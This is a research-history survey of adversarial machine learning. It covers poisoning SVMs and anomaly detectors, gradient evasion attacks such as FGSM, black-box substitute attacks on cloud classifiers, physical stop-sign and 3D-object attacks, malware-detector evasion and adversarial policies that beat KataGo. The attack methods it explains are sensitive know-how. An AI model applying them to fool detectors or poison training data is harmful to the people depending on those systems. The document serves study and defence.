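*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) defends the detector by changing how it measures variation. Ordinary PCA finds the directions with the most variance, and a few extreme values can greatly increase variance. *Antidote* instead uses the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. For example, the traffic volumes 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1.4 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If chaff turns the 12 into 50, the standard deviation rises to 16.2 but the median absolute deviation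 is still 1.

Nelson reports that the new detector performed about as well as the old one on clean data, and that 10% chaff affected it only slightly. A median stops being reliable once the attacker controls half the data, but someone adding that much traffic would probably be noticed for other reasons.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

All of these attacks required someone to understand a particular system well enough to spot its weakness. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov found a way to calculate a harmful training example in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that places the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible gap on either side. Only training examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side of it affect where the boundary goes.

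The attacker wants to add one example, x_c, with a chosen label, that makes the trained model as inaccurate as possible. To measure the damage, the attacker collects a separate set of correctly labelled examples, called a validation set. The problem is then

maximise over x_c: the loss of w* on the validation set

where w* = the weights that minimise the training objective on the training set plus x_c

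This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. The attacker searches for the worst example, and the training procedure searches for the best weights given that example.

Evasion takes much less computation than poisoning because the weights stay fixed while the attacker follows the gradient. In poisoning, every change to x_c also changes the weights, so the attacker has to retrain the model to measure the effect. Testing each pixel of a 784-pixel image separately would take 784 training runs for a single step.

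Biggio and colleagues calculated the slope for all the pixels at once, using a known set of equations that the weights of a trained SVM satisfy. The equations must still hold after x_c moves a little, so they can be solved for the resulting change in the weights. The slope is valid only while the same training examples determine the boundary, so the attack must take small steps and update the SVM after each one. It may also stop at a point that does more damage than nearby points but not the most damage possible. For a neural network, solving the inner problem takes a full training run, so later attacks of this kind needed much more computation.

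They tried the method on small images of handwritten digits, training each SVM on 100 images to tell two digits apart. The attack started with a copy of an image of one digit, labelled as the other, such as a 7 labelled as a 1, and then adjusted its pixels. The SVM misclassified 2% to 5% of test images before the adjustments and 15% to 20% after them. The adjustments straightened the lower part of the 7, making it look more like a 1.

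These were individual runs with very small training sets, and Biggio and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs. The attacker also knew all the training data and chose the label of the added image. The researchers acknowledged that a spammer usually cannot choose labels, because the filter's users assign them. A spammer also cannot always turn the calculated features back into a real email, whereas a list of pixel values is already an image.

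*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* notes that systems that retrain with few or no human labels are especially vulnerable to poisoning.

### Removing the poison

One defence is to find and remove harmful examples before training. Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each new message by its effect on the filter, a method they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). They trained SpamBayes on 20 messages with and without the new message, compared its accuracy on 50 others, and averaged the difference over five such samples. If the new message lowered accuracy too much, they left it out of the training data.

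RONI worked perfectly against emails filled with dictionary words. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. But RONI could not detect the attack on a competitor's bid, which targets a message that has not arrived yet, so the damage may not show up in a test on old mail. RONI also has to retrain the filter several times for every message it checks, although each training set is small.

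Their other defence left the attack messages in the training data and recalculated the scores at which the filter labels a message as spam or legitimate. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder even under attack. But when attack messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter marked almost all real spam as "unsure", so it was no longer much use.

Other defences look for unusual training examples. This is a reasonable way to find accidental errors, but a poisoned example need not be unusual. Newsome and colleagues' misleading worms were real worms, and the Boiling Frog attack increases its chaff slowly so that each week's chaff looks normal to a detector trained on the week before.

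*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* studied detectors that, like Barreno and colleagues' example, judge new data by its distance from an average. It found that an unconstrained attacker can poison such a detector effectively, but that suitable constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult. The constraints it analysed included limits on the attacker's share of the traffic and on the detector's false alarm rate.

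Later attackers designed their data to get past the outlier filters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes three such attacks, which needed only 3% poisoned data. They got past filters that compared each example with its nearest neighbours and filters that looked for unusually high training loss.

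## Gradient attacks and the discovery in neural networks, 2013–2015

By 2010 researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, because an attacker only had to find the features with the largest weights. Biggio and Roli recall a growing belief that nonlinear classifiers, in which a feature's effect depends on the rest of the input, would be safer. In 2013 an experiment on malicious PDF files seemed to confirm this belief.

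A PDF file can contain code that attacks the computer of whoever opens it. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) presented a detector that classifies files by their structure, ignoring the code. A PDF is a tree of objects, and each feature records whether the tree contains a particular path. Malicious files often had a path to a script that runs when the file is opened, and often lacked ordinary things like metadata.

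Šrndić and Laskov then attacked their own detector. They assumed an attacker who knew the whole model but could only add content to a file, since removing content might break the malicious code. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, failed after they added a single feature. A linear SVM was also easy to evade. The third classifier was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which is nonlinear. It scores a file x by comparing it with the training files:

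g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 if training file xᵢ is malicious and −1 if it is legitimate, αᵢ is the weight that file received in training, and b is a constant. The exponential is 1 for an identical file and shrinks towards 0 at a rate set by γ as the distance grows. The classifier labels a file malicious if the total is positive.

The additions that beat the linear SVM did not work on this SVM, so Šrndić and Laskov tried mimicry. They took the file that this SVM classified most confidently as legitimate and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files. The SVM missed 30 of the malicious files, up from 28 before the attack. (They reported the increase as 0.025%, but two in 5,000 is 0.04%.) The same attack reduced the linear SVM's detection accuracy to about 50%.

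They had no mathematical explanation for this, but suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert. They also suggested that models that are easy to interpret are easy to evade, since the decision tree was the easiest of the three to interpret and to evade. Biggio and Roli object that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple to fool nonlinear ones, so withstanding it was little evidence of security against a better attack.

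### Following the gradient downhill

The better attack came the same year from Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors. An attacker does not need to invert a nonlinear classifier, because the gradient gives the best small change to make from wherever the input currently is. The attack solves

minimise over x: g(x), while keeping x within distance d_max of the original x⁰

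The attack starts from the malicious file and takes small steps against the gradient of g, much as training does with the loss, recalculating the gradient after each step. If a step goes beyond the permitted distance, the attack moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. It stops when further steps no longer help.

The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so its direction never changes, but the gradient of the RBF SVM changes with every step. Each legitimate training file pulls the attack point towards itself and each malicious one pushes it away, though very distant files have almost no effect.

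The attack can fail where the classifier's score is almost flat. The neural network in these experiments output a probability g, whose gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 at g = 0.5, but only 0.0001 when the network gives a file a 99.99% probability of being malicious, which leaves the attack almost no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term to the objective, which they called the mimicry component, that favors moves towards regions with many legitimate examples.

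They tested the attack on PDF detectors that counted keywords, such as the labels that mark a page or a script. They used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, half of them for training. The attack could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any. Each detector's threshold allowed it to mistakenly block 0.5% of legitimate files.

Adding five to ten keywords got almost any malicious file past the linear SVM. The attack mostly repeated one keyword until its count reached the maximum, then moved on to the next best. The RBF SVM was harder to evade, but it also missed more files as the attack was allowed to add more keywords. The neural network resisted the plain gradient attack well, but only because the attack got stuck in flat regions, and it became much easier to evade when the mimicry component was added.

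These detectors used different features from Šrndić and Laskov's detector, so the experiment did not directly overturn their result. But Biggio and Roli report that Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

The attack also worked in a second set of tests, where the attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not its weights or training data. The attacker collected 100 other files, used the target to label them, trained a surrogate classifier on those labels and attacked the surrogate. The resulting files evaded the target only slightly less often than in the first set. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer, although the surrogate was always the same type of classifier as its target.

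Biggio and colleagues illustrated the method on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits by changing a 3 until an SVM classified it as a 7. They limited the total change to about the equivalent of turning 20 pixels from black to white. Without the mimicry component, the altered image barely resembled a 7, but the SVM reliably classified it as one. Adding the component made the image look like a mixture of the two digits. The SVM in this 2013 demonstration was linear, although Biggio and Roli later described the demonstration as an attack on nonlinear learners.

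### Turning photographs into ostriches

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, found the same weakness without looking for an attack. According to Chadha's lecture notes *What are adversarial examples?* (2020), Szegedy wanted to understand what an image classifier had learned. He took a picture of one object and used the gradient to change it in small steps until the network classified it as something else. Biggio and Roli write that Szegedy and his colleagues expected the background or the object's shape to change. The picture looked the same even after the network's classification changed.

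Szegedy did not publish the examples at once. In an interview, Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*, he recalled having them "lying in my drawer". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) presented them in December 2013 as one of two findings. The other was that single units in a network's upper layers were no more meaningful than random combinations of units.

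Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. As Carlini and Wagner explain, this is difficult to solve directly, so they solved an easier problem:

minimise over x′: c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′), with every pixel between 0 and 1

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image x. The second is the network's loss when the chosen wrong label is treated as correct, so it falls as the network assigns that label a higher probability. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too large, the image changes too little to lose its old label, and if c is too small, the image changes more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the value of c that gave the closest misclassified image. For each value, they minimised the objective with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses both the slope and an estimate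 of how the slope is changing.

In one set of examples, a network classified slightly altered photographs of quite different things as ostriches. The root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

The changes also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits in half and trained networks on each half. When they made adversarial examples for a network trained on one half, a network of the same design trained on the other half misclassified only 5.9% of them. These were the smallest changes that fooled the first network, averaging about 0.06 in size. When the same changes were enlarged to 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of the examples. Random noise of that size caused errors on less than 3%.

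The two networks shared no training images and neither was trained on the other's outputs, which made this stronger evidence of transfer than the surrogate experiment on PDF files. However, most of the examples failed on the second network when their perturbations were not enlarged, and in that respect the evidence was weaker.

### One step in the direction of the sign

L-BFGS needs many gradient calculations for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that one was often enough. Their fast gradient sign method changes an image x with correct label y to

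x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

where J is the loss and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0, if it is zero). Every pixel therefore moves by the full budget ε, up if brightening it would raise the loss and down if darkening it would. For logistic regression, no other change within the same L∞ budget does more damage. For a neural network the method is only an approximation, because the gradient may change along the way.

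Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of changes by itself, which looks like coloured static, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

The change to the panda was so small that an ordinary image file could not store it. *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow's post on the website KDnuggets, explains that he altered the 32-bit numbers fed into the network and that the published 8-bit version of the picture stayed the same. An attacker who could only upload ordinary image files would have needed a slightly larger change.

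Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how often the method worked on the whole test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked maxout networks, a type of neural network that was among the most accurate on these tests at the time.

| Model | Test images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in wrong answers |
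|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (no hidden layers) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network misclassified about 1% of unaltered digits. A budget of 0.25 changes each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change is easy to see, unlike the change to the panda. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the grounds that each pixel in MNIST is essentially either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

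The method was also fast enough to generate new adversarial examples throughout training, which is the basis of the defence known as adversarial training.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Szegedy's results had earlier led to speculation that the cause was extreme nonlinearity, perhaps with small pockets of error scattered between the correct answers.

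Their argument starts with a linear classifier, where changing one input moves the score by the size of the change times that input's weight. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε does best by moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score then rises by

ε · m · n

The budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so it stays the same as the number of pixels grows, while the effect on the score increases.

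Take a 224-by-224 colour picture again, with its 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and that the attacker may change each input by 1/255, a single brightness level. One change moves the score by only 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. But if all of them push the same way, the score moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

With the logistic formula and a threshold of 0, a score of −3 gives a probability of about 5%. Adding 5.9 raises the score to 2.9 and the probability to about 95%.

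Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each input goes up or down by 1/255 on the toss of a coin, the typical change in the score is

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The aligned change moves the score 388 times as far, though each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases. This is why a model can classify a noisy photograph correctly and still fail on an adversarial one that looks cleaner. With the same weights, the aligned change would move the score of a 784-pixel digit by only 0.03, so an attacker would need a much larger ε.

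Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. As they moved an image further along the fast gradient sign direction, the network's class scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers covered a wide, unbroken stretch, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets.

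It may also explain why attacks transfer between models. If the direction matters more than the exact point, an attack on one model should work on any other model whose gradient points roughly the same way, and models trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random starting points and averaged their outputs. The combined model misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those designed against just one.

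Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether different types of model made the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is much less linear, agreed with the maxout network only 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain every error or every case of transfer. Later researchers proposed other explanations, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

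The RBF network partly supports what Šrndić and Laskov had suspected. It still misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. An RBF unit responds only to inputs close to a stored point, so a long step in any direction lowers its confidence. For the same reason, it fails to recognise many ordinary variations, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper networks of such units well. Some kinds of nonlinearity help against these attacks, but not the kinds that made neural networks successful.

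### The smallest change or the most confident mistake

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong answer. Biggio and colleagues instead limited the size of the change and looked for the most confident wrong answer within that limit. In the example above, the score starts at −3 and has to pass 0 for the answer to change. An aligned change of about half a brightness level per input is enough, and a smallest-change attack stops there, with the model about 50% sure of the wrong answer. An attack that uses the full limit of one level raises the model's confidence to 95%.

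A defender could stop the first attack by moving the threshold from 0 to 0.5, but the second would still succeed. Biggio and colleagues went past the boundary for this reason. The extra margin also helps when the attacker has only a surrogate model, because the real model's boundary will be in a slightly different place. The rise from 5.9% to 43% when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their changes fits this explanation.

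Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should change the input as little as possible. Szegedy's group wanted to know how sensitive networks were, so it was right to measure the smallest change that caused an error. A security test should assume that attackers will change the input as much as their constraints allow. Biggio and Roli add that the average smallest change gives no worst-case guarantee, since some inputs may be much closer to the decision boundary than average.

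The two methods can measure the same thing, though, when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Anyone who knows the smallest successful change for every test image can calculate robust accuracy by counting how many of those changes fall within a given budget. The choice of method matters more when the attacker works from a surrogate or the defender can adjust the model afterwards.

### Who came first

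Many later papers date the discovery of adversarial examples to Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2014. In 2024 the conference named it runner-up for its first test-of-time award (NYU, *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*). Biggio and Roli object to dating the field from 2014. They point to attacks on spam filters from 2004 onwards and to their own group's gradient attack of 2013. They also complain that neural network researchers later rediscovered several things security researchers already knew, including surrogate models and attacks that take repeated gradient steps.

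Biggio and Roli accept that the two groups found gradient-based attacks independently. The University of Liechtenstein, where Laskov later worked, accepts this too, but it also credits him, Biggio and Nelson with the first attack that could bypass a model after training. That credit goes too far, because Lowd and Meek had already bypassed trained spam filters in 2005. The new contribution in 2013 was a general method for attacking nonlinear models, including neural networks.

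The gradient attack on PDF detectors and digits came out a few months before Szegedy's paper. Szegedy's paper showed, as the earlier work had not, that a change too small to see could defeat the best image classifiers of the time, and this result drew in many other researchers. Goodfellow, a co-author of Szegedy's paper, credited both groups in a lecture at Stanford. According to Chadha's notes, he listed Biggio first, for fooling neural networks, and then Szegedy, for fooling classifiers of ordinary photographs with imperceptible changes.

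## Attacks on physical objects, commercial services and game-playing programs, 2016–2026

By 2015 researchers could reliably fool neural networks, but mostly by feeding altered images directly into networks they had full access to. An attacker outside the laboratory may have to fool a model on a company's server, or one that sees an object through a camera from changing distances and angles. From 2016, several groups tested whether the attacks still worked under those conditions.

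### Attacking a model through a substitute

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed how to attack a network using a substitute model, starting from only about a hundred images. Such attacks had seemed impractical against networks trained on tens of thousands of labelled images, because the substitute had to be trained on similar data. The attacker could send images to the target and see only the class it assigned to each.

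In one version, the researchers drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, had the target label them, and trained a substitute on the answers. They then made a new image from each existing one:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_c(x))

Here c is the class the target assigned to x, F_c(x) is the substitute's output for that class, and λ is the step size, 0.1. The formula moves each image in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, because labels there give the most information about the target's decision boundary. The target labelled the new images, and the researchers retrained the substitute on the larger set. Each round doubled the set, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. When they added random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

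The researchers' first target was a digit classifier with an accuracy of about 95%, trained and hosted by the online service MetaMind. They used the fast gradient sign method on the substitute, with ε = 0.3, and sent the resulting images to the target, which misclassified 78.7% of them. A second substitute, whose training started from 150 standard test images, raised this to 84.2%. The substitutes were poor digit classifiers, with accuracies of 67% and 81%, but they only had to resemble the target near its decision boundary.

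The attack also worked on classifiers at Amazon and Google. Using a logistic regression substitute and 800 queries, it made Amazon's classifier mislabel 96.2% of the altered digits and Google's 88.9%. A refined version with 2,000 queries raised Google's figure to 97.7%. Lowd and Meek's attacker had typically needed more than 100,000 queries to disguise a single spam message, though that attacker was also trying to keep the changes close to the minimum. Once a substitute is trained, the attacker can alter any number of images without further queries.

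These results are weaker evidence about commercial products than the company names suggest, because Papernot and colleagues attacked models in their own accounts. They had uploaded a standard set of digits to each service, which then trained a classifier for them. Amazon's turned out to be a logistic regression, a type of model already known to be easy to fool. The changes to the images, at ε = 0.3, were also easy to see. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) attacked a more realistic target, Google's Cloud Vision service, which the company had trained on large amounts of its own data.

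Papernot and colleagues also attacked a traffic-sign classifier they had trained on their own computer, and it misclassified 64% to 69% of the altered images. They altered the image files, but someone who wants to mislead a passing car usually has to alter the sign itself.

### Making a change survive the camera

A change to an image file can be invisible and still work, because the network receives exactly the numbers the attacker chose. Attackers have much less control when they alter a physical object. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) notes that a camera may not register tiny changes, printers get colours slightly wrong, the attacker cannot alter the background, and the distance, angle and lighting keep changing.

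The first physical attacks kept most of these conditions steady. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone from roughly straight ahead, and found that the photographs could still fool a classifier. The same year, Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition by printing patterns on the frames of eyeglasses. They computed the patterns with a penalty for colours that a printer could not reproduce. In one test, the network identified a male researcher wearing the glasses as the actress Milla Jovovich. Eykholt and colleagues point out that pose, distance and lighting varied little in the glasses experiment.

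When the viewpoint changed, ordinary adversarial images often stopped working. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the changes of viewpoint in the calculation. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, solves

maximise over x′: E [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of lighting or some camera noise, and E is the average over all of them. The constant λ sets how heavily the calculation penalises visible changes. At each step the attacker draws a new batch of random transformations, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern.

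Suppose an attacker has two candidate patterns and calculates the probability of the target class from three viewpoints.

| Pattern | Front | Left | Right | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −2.00 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.43 |

Optimising for the front view alone would produce pattern A, which fails as soon as the camera moves. Pattern B has the better average because the logarithm heavily penalises any view where the attack fails. However, a pattern usually has to be more visible to work under a wider range of conditions.

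For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues treated the surface colours as the input and the computer rendering of the object as part of the transformation. From a given viewpoint, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of points on the surface, so the gradient is easy to calculate. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces, chose the target classes at random, and photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The table shows how Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, labelled the photographs.

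| Object | Chosen wrong class | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% (rifle) | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% (espresso) | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. The physical test used only two objects, but the researchers also tested 200 combinations of object and target class in simulation. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer from 83% of viewpoints in those tests.

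### Stop signs and cars

Eykholt and colleagues attacked full-sized road signs. They thought simulated transformations might miss some physical effects, so they also used photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles. They calculated a change to the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it on the most sensitive areas. They then confined the change to those areas, in shapes that looked like graffiti or abstract art, and printed it as black and white stickers.

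The laboratory tests used photographs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. For the road tests, the researchers filmed the sign with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer, a speed limit.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Road |
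|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of the laboratory successes were narrow. In one photograph, the classifier gave the speed limit a probability of 37% and the stop sign 31%. The attack was also white-box, on classifiers the researchers had built, and they cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With partly random cropping, the classifiers gave the attackers' chosen answer 70% and 60% of the time, and a wrong answer of any kind 90% and 100% of the time.

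A car has to find a sign in the scene before it can classify it, which requires a different kind of model called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested standard detectors on the altered signs, using data that Eykholt and colleagues had shared, and found that the signs did not fool the detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that their experiment concerned classifiers, and that they had since extended the method to a detector called YOLO. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts several such exchanges, in which one group declared physical attacks impractical and another soon produced a more robust attack. Its own attack leaves the sign unchanged and puts a sticker with small dots on the camera lens, which requires access to the camera.

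Sceptics also object that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues more generally that researchers who study an attack for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a real system and an attacker with a reason to use the attack against it. The best reply is that stickers are less conspicuous, because drivers will notice and report a missing sign but can still read one with a bit of graffiti. But this matters only if the attack also works on real cars and someone has a reason to carry it out.

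Evidence on real cars is mixed. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025, tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercial vehicles. Some attacks worked every time on particular functions of particular systems, but overall success rates were much lower than the original experiments suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign once they have detected it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work continuously as the car approaches. Researchers have kept developing new attacks, including those in two 2025 papers, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* and *The Outline of Deception*, which uses patches at the edge of the sign.

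### Malware detectors and real attackers

In 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced that it had got known malware past a machine-learning antivirus product from Cylance. Its researchers studied how the product scored files and found a strong bias towards content from a particular video game. When they appended text from that game to malicious files, the product classified most of them as safe, although the malicious code was unchanged.

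This was essentially a good word attack, which Lowd and Meek had described for spam filters fourteen years earlier. It worked against a commercial product, and the researchers did not need to calculate any gradients.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and academia argued that real attackers typically do not use gradients. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradients are hard to use against network intrusion detectors because outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients or freely query it, and because the features of network traffic depend on each other, so an attacker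 cannot adjust them one at a time. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public catalogue maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working system, but it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

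Attackers may still be able to fool a model without using gradients, however. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to Apruzzese and colleagues by pointing out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one, whereas a researcher would use the gradient to choose which to try. The random search takes more attempts but exploits the same weakness. The sceptics' evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that criminals use the methods in research papers, but less reason to doubt that they can fool learned models.

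### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Programs have played better than any human since the late 2010s. KataGo, the strongest program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself, so it had already faced an opponent searching for its mistakes. An attacker in a game is also limited to legal moves.

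In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any board position but had no access to its weights or gradients. It played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and was trained only on its own moves. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

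The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo did not search ahead. It exploited a technicality in the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Researchers trained a new adversary against the patched version of KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The adversary induced KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's network greatly overestimated the safety of such rings. It typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

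Searching further ahead helped, but KataGo remained vulnerable. The table shows how the second adversary did against KataGo without the patch. A visit is one step in KataGo's search, and 4,096 visits per move are enough to make it much stronger than the best humans.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

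The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. It also won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had not been trained against either.

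People could also learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. The bot had no connection with the team. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other programs.

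KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary could hardly win a game. But Wang and colleagues trained it further, with about half as much computing power as before, and it won 47% of games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own extra training, which had continued and now included more positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary to beat KataGo and then training KataGo to beat the adversary. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which gradually combines information from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts directly. All three programs lost to new versions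 of the ring attack.

| Defence | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| KataGo's extra training, to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences did make KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, it lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. One new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it attacked. The rings in the new attacks differed from the old ones in ways that hardly matter to a human, who can learn the general idea from a few examples.

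Because changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play. A program that only plays an opponent with the same blind spots may never get into the positions that would reveal them. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, but finding attacks takes a lot of computing power. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

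The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so it is unclear whether the ring attack still works in 2026. KataGo lost a match to a human in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin had a two-stone handicap, which put him about 18 points ahead at the start of the deciding game. He won that game by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. Pelrine, by contrast, had given KataGo a nine-stone handicap and won by exploiting a blind spot.

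## Defences for image classifiers that failed and that held, 2014–2026

Researchers have written more than 3,000 papers on defences for image classifiers, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. Most of the proposed defences train the classifier on adversarial examples, add a second model that detects and rejects them, or clean up each image before it reaches the classifier.

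Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later tests showed most defences for image classifiers were flawed, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defence was published. They warn that research on language models may repeat this pattern.

### Defensive distillation

In 2015 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains a network on the answers of an earlier one. A network gives each class a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

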